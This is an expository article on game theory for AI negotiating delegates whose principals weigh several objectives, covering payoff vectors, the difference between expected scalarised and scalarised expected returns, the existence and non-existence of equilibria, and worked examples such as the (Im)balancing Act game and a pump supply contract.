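# Equilibria and negotiation among AI agents whose priorities over several objectives are unknown

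## Agents, principals and payoffs in several objectives

In automated negotiation, computer programs make and respond to offers on behalf of people or organisations. Most contracts settle several issues at once, and the parties rarely reveal how they weigh one issue against another. Researchers analyse these negotiations using game theory, the study of which outcomes are stable when each party pursues its own interest, and multi-objective decision making, a branch of AI research on choices that are good in one respect and bad in another.

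A manufacturer needs pumps, and a supplier makes them. Each firm hands the negotiation to an AI agent, and the two agents must settle the price, delivery time and warranty length. The manufacturer cares most about delivery time because an idle production line would cost it more than a somewhat higher price. The supplier has pumps in stock and cares most about price. Each firm is a principal, the person or organisation an agent negotiates for. Each AI agent is a delegate, which chooses or negotiates for its principal. Price, delivery time and warranty length are the objectives, the separate things a principal cares about.

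*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had language models bargain over the sale of a car on ten terms, including price, days to delivery and warranty. The buyer could pay between $20,000 and $45,000 and the seller could accept between $25,000 and $55,000, so their ranges only partly overlapped. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that once a firm authorises an agent to bargain, the agent's offers and acceptances directly fix the contract, and that automation extends bargaining to supplier relationships too small for the firm to negotiate individually. Both the gains from good bargaining and any systematic errors then repeat across many contracts.

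The vocabulary of principals comes from the law of agency. A user who delegates a negotiation, writes Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, hands over authority to bind, private information and a stake in the outcome. The authority normally has limits. In Liu's test scenarios the principal sets a reservation value, the worst terms it would accept, and a more demanding threshold above which the delegate may accept without asking. (Lawyers call the person who acts for a principal the "agent"; computer scientists use that word for almost any program that acts, which is why "delegate" is the safer term.)

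A delegate needs numbers to compare contracts. A payoff vector lists an outcome's score on each objective. A utility function turns a payoff vector into one number, its worth to the principal. Suppose both firms score every term from 0 to 10. The manufacturer's weights are 0.2 on price, 0.6 on delivery and 0.2 on warranty, and the supplier's are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Two possible contracts then compare as follows, with scores in the order price, delivery, warranty.

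| Contract | Manufacturer's payoff vector | Manufacturer's utility | Supplier's payoff vector | Supplier's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price, slow delivery | (8, 2, 5) | 3.8 | (2, 8, 5) | 3.2 |
| Higher price, fast delivery | (5, 8, 5) | 6.8 | (5, 2, 5) | 4.7 |

Moving from the slow contract to the fast one is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Both firms gain because each concedes on the objective it values less. If having no contract is worth 3 to each firm, the surplus, or total gain over no agreement, is 1.0 for the slow contract and 5.5 for the fast one. Adding the two firms' gains assumes that their utilities share a scale, such as money. Delegates that haggled over price alone, or did not know which objective mattered to whom, could easily settle on the slow contract and miss most of the available surplus.

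### Games and equilibria

Game theory describes a one-shot interaction as a normal-form game, which has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function that gives each player a number for every combination of actions. A player may pick one action, which is a pure strategy, or choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities, which is a mixed strategy. The value of a mixed strategy is its expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs for all combinations of actions, weighted by the probability of each combination.

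A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Write sᵢ for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and pᵢ for player i's expected payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ,

pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ pᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get −1 each, and two who both defect get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. A stable outcome therefore need not be efficient. Some other games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit a player who favors some actions over others, so in equilibrium each player chooses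 each action with probability 1/3.

John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite normal-form game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The theorem applies to games whose payoffs are single numbers.

### Vectors in place of numbers

A multi-objective normal-form game has players and actions like any normal-form game, but each player receives a payoff vector with one entry per objective. Blackwell (1956) studied repeated games with such payoffs in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*. In *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, a 1956 memorandum published in a journal in 1959, Shapley defined equilibria for games whose players cannot say what one component is worth in terms of another.

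*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a survey by Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), gives a small example in which two commuters travel between the same two places and each chooses a taxi or a train. The taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, while the train costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. If both take the taxi, they split the fare. With the fare and the minutes written as negative payoffs, in that order, a commuter gets (−10, −10) in a shared taxi, (−20, −10) in a taxi alone and (−5, −30) on the train.

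What the commuters will do depends on their utility functions. The simplest kind is linear, a weighted sum of the objectives:

u(p) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_d p_d,

where d is the number of objectives and the weights w express the principal's priorities. By convention the weights are not negative and add up to 1. Take two commuters with the same weights. If they weigh cost and time equally, a shared taxi is worth −10 to each, a taxi alone −15 and the train −17.5, so both take the taxi whatever the other does. If the weight on cost is 0.7, the values become −10, −17 and −12.5, and now each wants to do what the other does: sharing a taxi is an equilibrium and so is both taking the train. At a weight of 0.9 the values are −10, −19 and −7.5, and the train is the better choice regardless. One table of payoff vectors thus yields three different strategic situations. A commuter who knows the fares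 and timetables perfectly, but not the other commuter's weights, cannot tell which situation holds.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) rejects treating the objectives themselves as players, with "price" bargaining against "delivery" inside each firm. An equilibrium between objectives is a compromise that ignores how much the principal values each one, so it guarantees the principal nothing.

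Linear utility is convenient and sometimes correct. If the objectives are quantities of goods that the principal can buy and sell on an open market, Hayes and colleagues note, then the market prices serve as the weights. But a weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one objective make up for any loss on another, and many principals do not think that way. The pump buyer may have a date after which the production line stops, and no discount then helps. A minimum-threshold utility captures this:

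u(p) = r if p_k ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where p_k is the payoff on the critical objective k, t is the minimum the principal needs and r is the worth of reaching it. The function jumps at t, and no choice of weights reproduces the jump. Even so, most of the theory on games with several objectives assumes linear utility, as Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, observe in reviewing it.

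### Averaging before or after applying the utility function

Non-linear utility raises a question that single-number payoffs hide. When outcomes vary, because players randomise or the world does, a delegate has to average something. It can average the utilities of single outcomes, or it can average the payoff vectors and then ask what the average is worth. With P(a) for the probability of outcome a and p(a) for its payoff vector, the two criteria are:

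ESR = E[u(p)] = Σₐ P(a) · u(p(a))

SER = u(E[p]) = u(Σₐ P(a) · p(a))

To scalarise is to turn a vector into one number. ESR stands for expected scalarised returns and SER for scalarised expected returns. The two are always equal for linear utility, because the weighted sum of averages equals the average of weighted sums, but they can differ greatly for non-linear utility.

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between ESR and SER with a commuter who wants a balance of speed and comfort, so utility is their product: u(p₁, p₂) = p₁ · p₂. Half the trips give (0, 2), slow but comfortable, and half give (2, 0), fast but uncomfortable. Under ESR the commuter applies the utility function to each trip and then averages the results, which gives ½ · (0 · 2) + ½ · (2 · 0) = 0, because every trip scores zero on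 one objective. Under SER the commuter first averages the same trips to (1, 1) and then applies the utility function, which gives 1 · 1 = 1.

ESR is right when each play matters to the principal by itself, and SER when only the long-run average matters. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, SER fits an employee whose employer lets early days make up for late ones, while ESR fits an employee whose employer fines every late arrival. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs a day, and cares about average power use and speed, with a patient who will undergo a treatment once.

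The choice between SER and ESR could decide the pump buyer's contract. Suppose the production line stops unless parts arrive within 14 days, and a supplier delivers in 6 days half the time and in 20 days the other half, an average of 13 days. If an on-time delivery has a utility of 1 and a late one has a utility of 0, this supplier scores 1 under SER but 0.5 under ESR. If every late shipment halts production, a delegate that maximises SER is pursuing the wrong goal, even if its instructions state the threshold correctly. The delegate therefore needs to know both the principal's utility function and whether to apply it before or after averaging.

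Principals in the same game can also differ in whether they use ESR or SER. Ropke and colleagues describe an occasional gym-goer, who judges each workout by itself, sharing a small gym with an athlete who wants to balance running and weightlifting over time. The gym-goer always runs, so the athlete gets (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting. The athlete values a payoff by multiplying its two numbers. Either workout alone is worth 4, but alternating evenly averages (2.5, 2.5), which is worth 6.25 under SER. Under ESR, the athlete would have no reason to alternate.

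ESR replaces each payoff vector with a single number before anyone randomises, so the game becomes an ordinary normal-form game and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Under SER with non-linear utility, this reduction fails, and a game may have no Nash equilibrium.

A principal may also need more than one criterion. Mertens and colleagues consider workers who handle toxic substances, where a high dose can cause injury within a day, a moderate one over a month, and a low one over years. The best work schedule on one timescale may not be the best on another. Their numerical example has only three workers and three tasks, so it shows that this conflict can occur, but not how common it is. Purchasing is plausibly similar, since a late shipment does harm immediately, while overspending does harm through the annual average.

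### Three senses of "unknown"

Papers on negotiation often describe preferences as unknown or uncertain, but they use these words in at least three senses, which differ in who doesn't know the preferences.

Priorities may be *unknown to the other side*. The manufacturer's delegate knows that delivery comes first, but the supplier's delegate does not. This is the usual meaning in bargaining theory, where such private information can make it hard for even competent negotiators to reach an efficient agreement. The other side may also know the priorities in part. In the car negotiations of Cosentino and colleagues, each agent has a private weighted sum over the contract terms. In some conditions, the researchers give an agent a ranked list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible, so it knows their order but not their weights. This secrecy is often deliberate,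 since a supplier who learns that the buyer is desperate for early delivery can charge for it.

A principal's priorities may also be partly *unknown to the delegate*. The principal wants the delegate to know them, but people find it hard to state exact trade-offs. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can easily specify cost and travel time but struggles to put a figure on comfort or reliability; a planning system can show the traveller several candidate journeys and learn from how the traveller ranks them. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020), in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, built a negotiating agent that receives an incomplete set of its user's preferences and searches for the utility function that best approximates them. Estimating a utility function from a party's offers, choices or answers is called utility inference, and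 a delegate can apply it to its own principal as well as to its opponent.

Sometimes a principal has not yet formed the preference that an agent is trying to infer. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with users, includes preferences that a user forms only after the agent reveals relevant information, so direct questions cannot elicit them. For example, a purchasing manager may have no view on warranty terms until the delegate reports how often the pumps fail.

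Finally, priorities may be *unknown to the designer* when the designer trains the system or analyses the game. A company that sells negotiating agents to thousands of firms cannot build in each firm's priorities. Hayes and colleagues call this the unknown utility function scenario. They propose preparing a coverage set, a collection of strategies that contains at least one optimal strategy for every utility function the eventual user might have. The user's priorities then determine which strategy to use. This approach is simplest for a single decision-maker, because among several negotiators the best strategy also depends on what the others do.

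This last kind of ignorance motivated Shapley's work on vector payoffs. In a historical note to the journal version, *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* (Shapley and Rigby, 1959), Rigby recounts how a military research group modelled a combat situation in which each pair of strategies produced both a delay and losses for the moving force. Some rate of exchange between delay and losses had to exist, but every attempt to estimate it failed, so the group solved the game for several arbitrary weightings instead. Shapley therefore assumed that neither player had any prior opinion about which component mattered more. Later work on such games uses the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player alone can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. An analyst can check that condition without knowing anyone's weights. Ropke and colleagues note that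 it usually concerns expected payoff vectors, which places it under SER.

One negotiation can involve all three kinds of ignorance. The manufacturer might buy a delegate whose developer knew nothing about pumps, brief it with a few sentences about urgency, and send it to bargain with a supplier that has seen neither the brief nor the production schedule. Removing one kind of ignorance does not remove the others. For example, a long interview with the purchasing manager would teach the delegate a good deal about its principal but nothing about the supplier.

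## Proofs about equilibria when utilities are known

Even if every player knows every payoff vector, every utility function, and whether each player uses ESR or SER, the game may have no stable outcome under SER. Whether it has one depends on the shape of the utility functions and on whether players can change what they do between plays.

### Games that reduce to ordinary games

Rădulescu and colleagues prove that every finite multi-objective normal-form game has at least one Nash equilibrium under ESR. Their proof constructs an ordinary game with the same players and actions. Wherever player i would have received the payoff vector pᵢ(a), it now receives the single number

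fᵢ(a) = uᵢ(pᵢ(a)).

Researchers call the new game the trade-off game. Each player's expected payoff in it equals their ESR in the original game. A change of strategy therefore helps a player in one game if and only if it helps them in the other, so the two games have the same equilibria. The trade-off game has finitely many actions and single-number payoffs, so Nash's theorem applies to it directly.

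The proof puts no condition on the utility functions, which may even be discontinuous. It therefore covers a pump buyer whose production line stops after a fixed date, provided the buyer judges each shipment separately. The equilibrium exists whether or not the players know each other's utility functions, but computing it requires all of them. To check only its own part of the equilibrium, a player needs its own utility function and the other players' strategies.

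The guarantee extends to SER when utility is linear, because the two criteria are then equal. For example, the two commuters who put a weight of 0.7 on cost have three equilibria: sharing a taxi, both taking the train, and each taking the taxi with probability 9/14. In the third, a commuter who takes the taxi gets an average payoff vector of about (−13.57, −10), which has utility −12.5. Averaging the utilities of a shared taxi (−10) and a taxi alone (−17) with the same probabilities also gives −12.5. The train has utility −12.5 too, so neither commuter gains by changing strategy.

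### A game with no equilibrium under SER

Non-linear utility can remove every equilibrium. Rădulescu and colleagues show this with the (Im)balancing Act game, in which two players each choose left, middle or right, and both receive the same payoff vector.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: left** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Player 1: middle** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
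| **Player 1: right** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

The two entries always add up to 4. Player 1's utility is u₁(p) = p₁² + p₂², which is highest when one objective gets all 4. Player 2's utility is u₂(p) = p₁ · p₂, which is highest when each objective gets 2.

The game is easier to analyse if left counts as zero steps, middle as one and right as two. Each step, by either player, moves one unit from the first objective to the second. A player who mixes takes some average number of steps. Call this average x for player 1 and y for player 2; each can be any number from 0 to 2. With s = x + y, the expected payoff vector is (4 − s, s), and the utilities under SER are

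u₁ = (4 − s)² + s² = 8 + 2(s − 2)²

u₂ = (4 − s) · s = 4 − (s − 2)².

Player 1 wants s as far from 2 as possible, while player 2 wants s to equal 2. Player 2 can always achieve this by choosing y = 2 − x, which lies between 0 and 2 whatever x is. So s would have to equal 2 in any equilibrium. But at s = 2 player 1 gets its lowest possible utility, 8, and any change in x would raise it. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

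If both players start at middle, player 1 gains by moving to left, which produces (3, 1) and raises its utility from 8 to 10. Player 2 then moves to right, which restores (2, 2). Player 1 switches to right to reach (0, 4), which gives it a utility of 16, player 2 switches to left, and the switching never ends. The players also never come close to settling, because whatever their strategies are, at least one of them can gain 2/3 or more by switching. Player 2 can always gain (s − 2)² by restoring the balance, and player 1 can always gain at least 2 − 2(s − 2)² by moving to one of the extremes, so if player 2's possible gain is below 2/3, player 1's is above 2/3.

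Under ESR, the same game has an equilibrium in which player 2 plays middle and player 1 tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right. Each play gives (3, 1) or (1, 3), so player 1 gets a utility of 10 and player 2 gets 3. Under SER, tossing the coin is worse for player 1, because the payoffs are averaged to (2, 2) before utility is calculated.

### A condition that guarantees an equilibrium

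Ropke and colleagues prove that a game has an equilibrium under SER if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. A continuous function has no jumps. A function is quasiconcave if a blend of two payoff vectors is never worth less than the less valuable of the two:

u(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≥ min{u(p), u(q)} for every λ between 0 and 1.

Roughly, a principal with quasiconcave utility prefers a moderate result on every objective to an extreme result on one. Linear utility is quasiconcave, and so is the product p₁ · p₂ when payoffs are not negative. Player 1's utility in the (Im)balancing Act game is not quasiconcave, since (4, 0) and (0, 4) are worth 16 each but their midpoint, (2, 2), is worth only 8.

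The proof turns the finite game into a continuous game, in which a player picks a point from a continuous range instead of an action from a list. With two actions, for example, a mixed strategy is a probability between 0 and 1, and that probability is the player's move in the continuous game. The payoff from a set of moves is the SER of the corresponding mixed strategies in the original game. This payoff is continuous because small changes in the probabilities change the expected payoff vector only slightly, and small changes in the vector change its utility only slightly.

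By an established theorem, such a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies if each player's set of moves is closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains every blend of its members), and each player's payoff is continuous, and quasiconcave in the player's own move. Sets of mixed strategies meet the condition on moves. To check the condition on payoffs, Ropke and colleagues hold the other players' strategies fixed and blend two strategies of player i. The expected payoff vector of the blend is the same blend of the two expected payoff vectors, so if uᵢ is quasiconcave, the blend's utility is at least that of the worse strategy. The continuous game therefore has a pure equilibrium. Its moves are mixed strategies of the original game, so the original game has an equilibrium too.

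Quasiconcavity ensures that every mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, so there are no gaps among a player's best replies. In the (Im)balancing Act game, player 1's best reply is left when y is below 1 and right when y is above 1. At y = 1, left and right are equally good but every mixture of them is worse, which leaves a gap. The two players' best replies could meet only at x = 1 and y = 1, which falls in that gap, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

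The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails it may still have an equilibrium. It also excludes utility functions with a minimum threshold, such as the pump buyer's deadline, which are important in practice. These functions are quasiconcave but jump at the threshold, so the theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium when a buyer applies one to average delivery time.

### A game in which mixing always hurts

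Convex utility functions give no such guarantee. Ropke and colleagues construct a game with two actions in which both players have the utility function u(p) = p₁² + p₂². This function is strictly convex, so a weighted average of two different payoff vectors always has a lower utility than the same weighted average of their utilities. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff vector, then the column player's, with the utilities after the arrow.

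| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | (2, 0); (1, 0) → 4; 1 | (1, 0); (0, 2) → 1; 4 |
| **Row: B** | (0, 1); (2, 0) → 1; 4 | (0, 2); (0, 1) → 4; 1 |

The utilities are those of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. One player always wants to switch, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. In ordinary matching pennies, it is an equilibrium for both players to toss their coins. Under ESR this is also an equilibrium here, and each player gets 2.5 on average.

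Under SER, however, mixing lowers a player's utility in this game. Suppose the column player mixes evenly. The row player can expect (1.5, 0) from A or (0, 1.5) from B, each worth 2.25. If the row player also mixes evenly, it expects (0.75, 0.75), which is worth only 1.125. Ropke and colleagues prove more generally that a player with strictly convex utility can mix in equilibrium only among actions that produce the same expected payoff vector. In this game the vectors always differ, because each player has one action that pays off only on the first objective and another that pays off only on the second. Any equilibrium would therefore have to be in pure strategies, and no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

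Like the (Im)balancing Act game, this game has no equilibrium even with complete information. The players here agree completely about what a good payoff vector looks like, whereas those in the (Im)balancing Act game disagree.

### Comparing equilibria under ESR and SER

Even when a game has equilibria under both criteria, they may have nothing in common. In another example from Ropke and colleagues, both players always receive the same vector: (1, 0) if both play A, (0, 1) if they play different actions, and (−10, 0) if both play B. Both have the utility function

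u(p) = 0.1p₁ + max(0, p₁) · max(0, p₂).

Under ESR, the four outcomes are worth 0.1, 0, 0 and −1 to each player. A is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play A. Under SER, a player facing an opponent who always plays A does best by playing A 55% of the time and B 45%. The average vector is then (0.55, 0.45) and both players get a utility of 0.3025. These two strategies form an equilibrium, whichever player uses which, but both playing A is not an equilibrium.

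Optimising the wrong criterion can therefore lower the principals' utility. If two delegates optimise ESR for principals who care about the long-run average, each principal gets a utility of 0.1 when 0.3025 was available. But if each delegate assumes that the other will always play A, and so plays A 55% of the time and B 45%, they both play B about a fifth of the time. The first objective then averages about −1.72, and each principal's utility falls to about −0.17. To avoid this, the delegates have to know which of the two equilibria they are in, and they can't work that out from each other's utility functions alone.

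The criteria are much more closely related for pure strategies. If payoffs are deterministic and no one mixes, every play produces the same vector, so averaging before or after applying the utility function makes no difference. Ropke and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium under SER is also one under ESR, whatever the utility functions. A player who cannot gain under SER by switching to any other strategy also cannot gain under ESR by switching to another single action. Under ESR, the utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its actions, so it cannot exceed the utility of the best one.

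The converse holds if every utility function is quasiconvex, meaning that a blend of two payoff vectors is never worth more than the better of the two. Mixing then cannot improve on the best single action under SER either. The utility functions need not be continuous. Linear utilities are quasiconvex, and so is a utility that depends only on whether one objective reaches a threshold, because if two payoffs both miss the threshold, so does any blend of them.

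When a player's utility is not quasiconvex, mixing actions can be a profitable deviation under SER even if no single action is. Rădulescu and colleagues give a three-action game in which the column player's utility is the product of its payoffs, which is not quasiconvex, and they list three pure equilibria under SER. One of them has the payoff vector (4, 1), worth 4 to the column player. If that player switched one time in six to an action that pays (1, 2), its average payoff would be about (3.5, 1.17), worth roughly 4.08. The outcome is therefore not an equilibrium under SER, although it is one under ESR.

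For quasiconvex utilities, an analyst who knows every player's utility function can find all the pure equilibria by computing the trade-off game and checking each combination of actions. The analyst needn't know which players use ESR and which use SER, because Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2023) show in *A Study of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* that the set of pure equilibria is the same for any mix of the two. As an example of a mixed game, they describe an employer who repeatedly offers the same terms to different job seekers. The employer wants a balanced team, so it cares about the average (SER), while each applicant plays only once (ESR). They add that some classes of game always have a pure equilibrium, so if the trade-off game belongs to one of them and utilities are quasiconvex, the original game has a pure equilibrium too.

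These results have two limits. The set of pure equilibria may be empty, as in the matching-pennies example. The results also require each combination of actions to produce one definite payoff vector. If a pump supplier's delivery times are erratic, this requirement fails, and ESR and SER can differ even if no agent plays a mixed strategy.

### Signals from a mediator

If players cannot settle on strategies independently, they may be able to coordinate through a mediator. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately recommends to each player its action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. In ordinary games, every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and the recommendations can sometimes give players higher payoffs than a Nash equilibrium does.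 Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Suitable recommendations give each driver an average payoff of 5.25, compared with about 4.67 in the equilibrium in which both randomise independently.

Under SER, a player can evaluate such recommendations in two ways. If the device sends one signal that stays in force, the player averages the payoff vectors it can expect given that signal, then applies its utility function. Rădulescu and colleagues compare this to an electricity price that stays fixed for an hour while households decide every ten minutes whether to run an appliance. If the device sends a new signal for every play, the player averages the payoff vectors over all the signals before applying its utility function.

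With one fixed signal, the (Im)balancing Act game can have a correlated equilibrium although it has no Nash equilibrium. Rădulescu and colleagues propose always recommending middle to player 2, and recommending left to player 1 with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. Neither player gains by switching to another single action, the only kind of deviation covered by their definition. But player 2 can do better by mixing middle and right evenly, which changes its expected payoffs from (2.5, 1.5) to (2, 2) and raises its utility from 3.75 to 4.

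The example is easy to repair by having the device recommend left and right to player 1 with equal probability. Middle alone then gives player 2 an expected vector of (2, 2), the best it can get. Player 1 gets 10 from obeying either recommendation and can't improve on that. So the conclusion of Rădulescu and colleagues holds even when players can respond to a signal by mixing. It depends on player 2 not finding out which signal player 1 received. If player 2 saw the payoff (3, 1) several times in a row, it would infer that player 1 always plays left and would switch to right.

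If the players average over many signals, the game no longer has a correlated equilibrium, because under any distribution of recommendations at least one player has a reason to disobey. Player 1 can ignore its signals and always play left or always play right, and one of these choices makes s differ from 2 by at least 1. Player 2 can ignore its signals and bring s back to 2.

### How much does non-existence matter?

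Economists met a similar problem three decades earlier with preferences over gambles. Nash's theorem relies on players who maximise expected utility, and the preferences of such players satisfy a condition called independence. This means that someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B, as long as the other 50% is the same in both cases. SER with non-linear utility can violate independence, as in the example of the commuter who prefers an even mixture of fast and comfortable trips to either kind alone.

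Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, studied games between players whose preferences violate the independence axiom. In one example, the row player wins an amount a from the column player if both choose their first action, wins b if both choose their second, and wins nothing otherwise. If a and b differ and at least one player dislikes randomising even between equally good options, no Nash equilibrium exists. If a equals b, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each action with probability 1/2, because neither can then change the distribution of money. Crawford concludes that such exceptions are extremely rare. Ropke and colleagues' game has the same structure with payoff vectors in place of money, and Crawford notes that his analysis extends to vector outcomes.

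Ropke and colleagues defend quasiconcave utility, which rules out a dislike of randomising, as a standard assumption in economics, but the experiments that Crawford reviews give it less support. In one, by Coombs and Huang, 45% of subjects' rankings of gambles were inconsistent with expected utility. Of these, 59% indicated a liking for mixtures and 41% a dislike of them, and later experiments found a roughly equal split. These were choices between gambles for money, so they are weak evidence of how a firm weighs price against delivery, but they suggest that a dislike of randomising is not rare.

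Crawford's remedy is to change the definition of equilibrium. In an *equilibrium in beliefs*, the probabilities describe what the opponent believes about a player's choice, so the player need not randomise. Each choice the opponent considers possible must be a best reply. Crawford proves that every finite game with continuous preferences has such an equilibrium. In the (Im)balancing Act game, player 1 could always play left or always play right, and player 2, thinking the two equally likely, would play middle. This has the same pattern and the same weakness as the repaired one-signal equilibrium. SER is meant for many plays, over which player 2 would notice which side player 1 had chosen.

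Whether players can commit to randomising also matters. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (Phade and Anantharam, 2020) studies players who overweight small probabilities, as people do in many experiments. In one example, Alice values a 34% chance of $20,000 at 969 and a 17% chance of $30,000 at 932. She values a lottery that gives her the first gamble with probability 16/17 and the second with probability 1/17 at 1,023, more than either gamble alone. But if the lottery selects the second gamble, she will want to switch, so she needs a trusted party or a device to carry out the result without consulting her again. A randomised choice carried out this way is called a black-box strategy. An AI delegate could carry one out for its principal by acting on a randomised plan without checking back.

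They distinguish four kinds of equilibrium according to whether players randomise through such a device and whether opponents are uncertain about what they chose. An equilibrium always exists if opponents may be uncertain, with or without the device, but may not exist if opponents know each player's action or black-box strategy exactly. Each payoff in their model is a single number, so the results do not automatically apply to SER. The comparison is still informative because a Nash equilibrium under SER also requires each player to adopt a fixed mixture that the others predict correctly.

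Röpke, Groenland and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games*, keep the assumption of correct predictions but let players randomise once, before play starts, over which mixed strategy to use. They call this a hierarchical strategy. Every game with continuous utility functions has an equilibrium in such strategies. The initial draw differs from ordinary mixing because a player who tosses a coin to choose between two fixed strategies receives the average of the strategies' utilities, not the utility of their average vector. In the (Im)balancing Act game, player 1 can toss a coin once and then always play left or always play right, while player 2 always plays middle. Player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 3, and neither can do better.

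A more basic objection applies when the game is actually repeated. The argument is an inference from Nash's theorem, not a result from these papers. Suppose that two players play the game T times and that each principal's final utility depends on the average payoff vector over those plays. A pure strategy in the repeated game specifies an action for each play after every possible history. There are finitely many such strategies, and each pair of them produces exactly one average vector and therefore one utility for each player. The repeated game is therefore finite, so it has a Nash equilibrium whatever the shape of the utility functions.

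SER leads to a different conclusion because it restricts each player to one fixed mixed strategy. If both players use such strategies over a long series, the average payoff settles near its expected value, and with continuous utility the principal's final utility comes close to SER. The players then have the same options as in the analysis above, and an equilibrium can fail to exist because of the restriction on strategies, not because principals care about averages.

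Without the restriction, we can find an equilibrium of the (Im)balancing Act game, assuming the players see the payoff after each play. Player 2 counts how many steps the total is above or below an average of two per play. It plays middle when the count is zero, and left or right to push the count back when it is off by one. Player 1 can then move the count by at most one step in either direction, so the final average is at most 1/T from balance, and the squared distance is at most 1/T². Player 1 can guarantee an expected squared distance of at least 1/T² by tossing a coin between left and right in the last play. The two bounds are equal, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

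| How the players play | Equilibrium? | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, under ESR | Yes | 10 | 3 |
| One fixed mixed strategy each, under SER | No | – | – |
| T times, without seeing earlier results | Yes | 10 | 3 |
| T times, seeing each result | Yes | 8 + 2/T² | 4 − 1/T² |

If the players see the result of each play, player 1 expects 8.02 and player 2 expects 3.99 after ten plays. Under SER the players would keep changing strategies in response to each other, but in this repeated game player 2 very nearly wins. If the players cannot see earlier results, player 1 does best to toss a coin once at the start and follow that toss in every play, as it would with a hierarchical strategy.

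Fixed strategies can also yield less utility than coordinated cycles in games that do have equilibria under SER. *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which both players receive (10, 2) if they both play A, (2, 10) if they both play B, and (0, 0) if their actions differ. Each player's utility is the product of the two objectives. If they alternate together between A and B, they average (6, 6), which gives each a utility of 36, and neither gains by leaving the cycle. The most they can each get with fixed, independent mixtures is 20, by both playing the same action every time.

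Some real situations do restrict an agent to one fixed strategy. Röpke, Groenland and colleagues mention bidders who must hand a strategy to an automated auctioneer and cannot adjust it for a number of rounds. A firm that runs the same negotiating agent in thousands of simultaneous negotiations is similarly restricted, because no result arrives in time to change the next offer. The non-existence results are a real concern for such delegates. A delegate that negotiates with the same supplier month after month, however, can correct an imbalance as it builds up, as player 2 does in the repeated game. To do so, it must know its own principal's utility function and the running average of the payoffs, but it needs no information about the supplier's utility function.

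## Proofs about equilibria when priorities are unknown

The equilibria discussed so far are defined for particular utility functions. An analyst who does not know those functions can look for strategies that are stable for every utility function the players might have, but such strategies are rare. Weaker equilibria, whose strategies are stable for some utility functions or on average given how likely each one is, exist in far more games but guarantee a principal less.

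### Strategies that are stable for every utility function

In an ideal equilibrium, each player's strategy gives it the best attainable result on every objective at once, given what the others do. With pᵢ for player i's expected payoff vector, the condition is

pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ pᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) on every objective, for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ.

An ideal equilibrium satisfies the Nash condition for each entry of the payoff vector separately. Voorneveld, Grahn and Dufwenberg (2000) proposed the concept in *Ideal equilibria in noncooperative multicriteria games* because analysts usually don't know the weights players put on their objectives.

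A pure ideal equilibrium is stable for every increasing utility function, meaning one that never falls when a result improves on some objective. A player who switches to another action gets a vector that is no better in any entry, so its utility cannot rise. Mixing actions does not help either, because under ESR the player gets an average of utilities that are no higher, and under SER it gets the utility of an average vector that is no better. The proof covers even the pump buyer's deadline, and nobody needs to know any player's utility function or whether that player uses ESR or SER.

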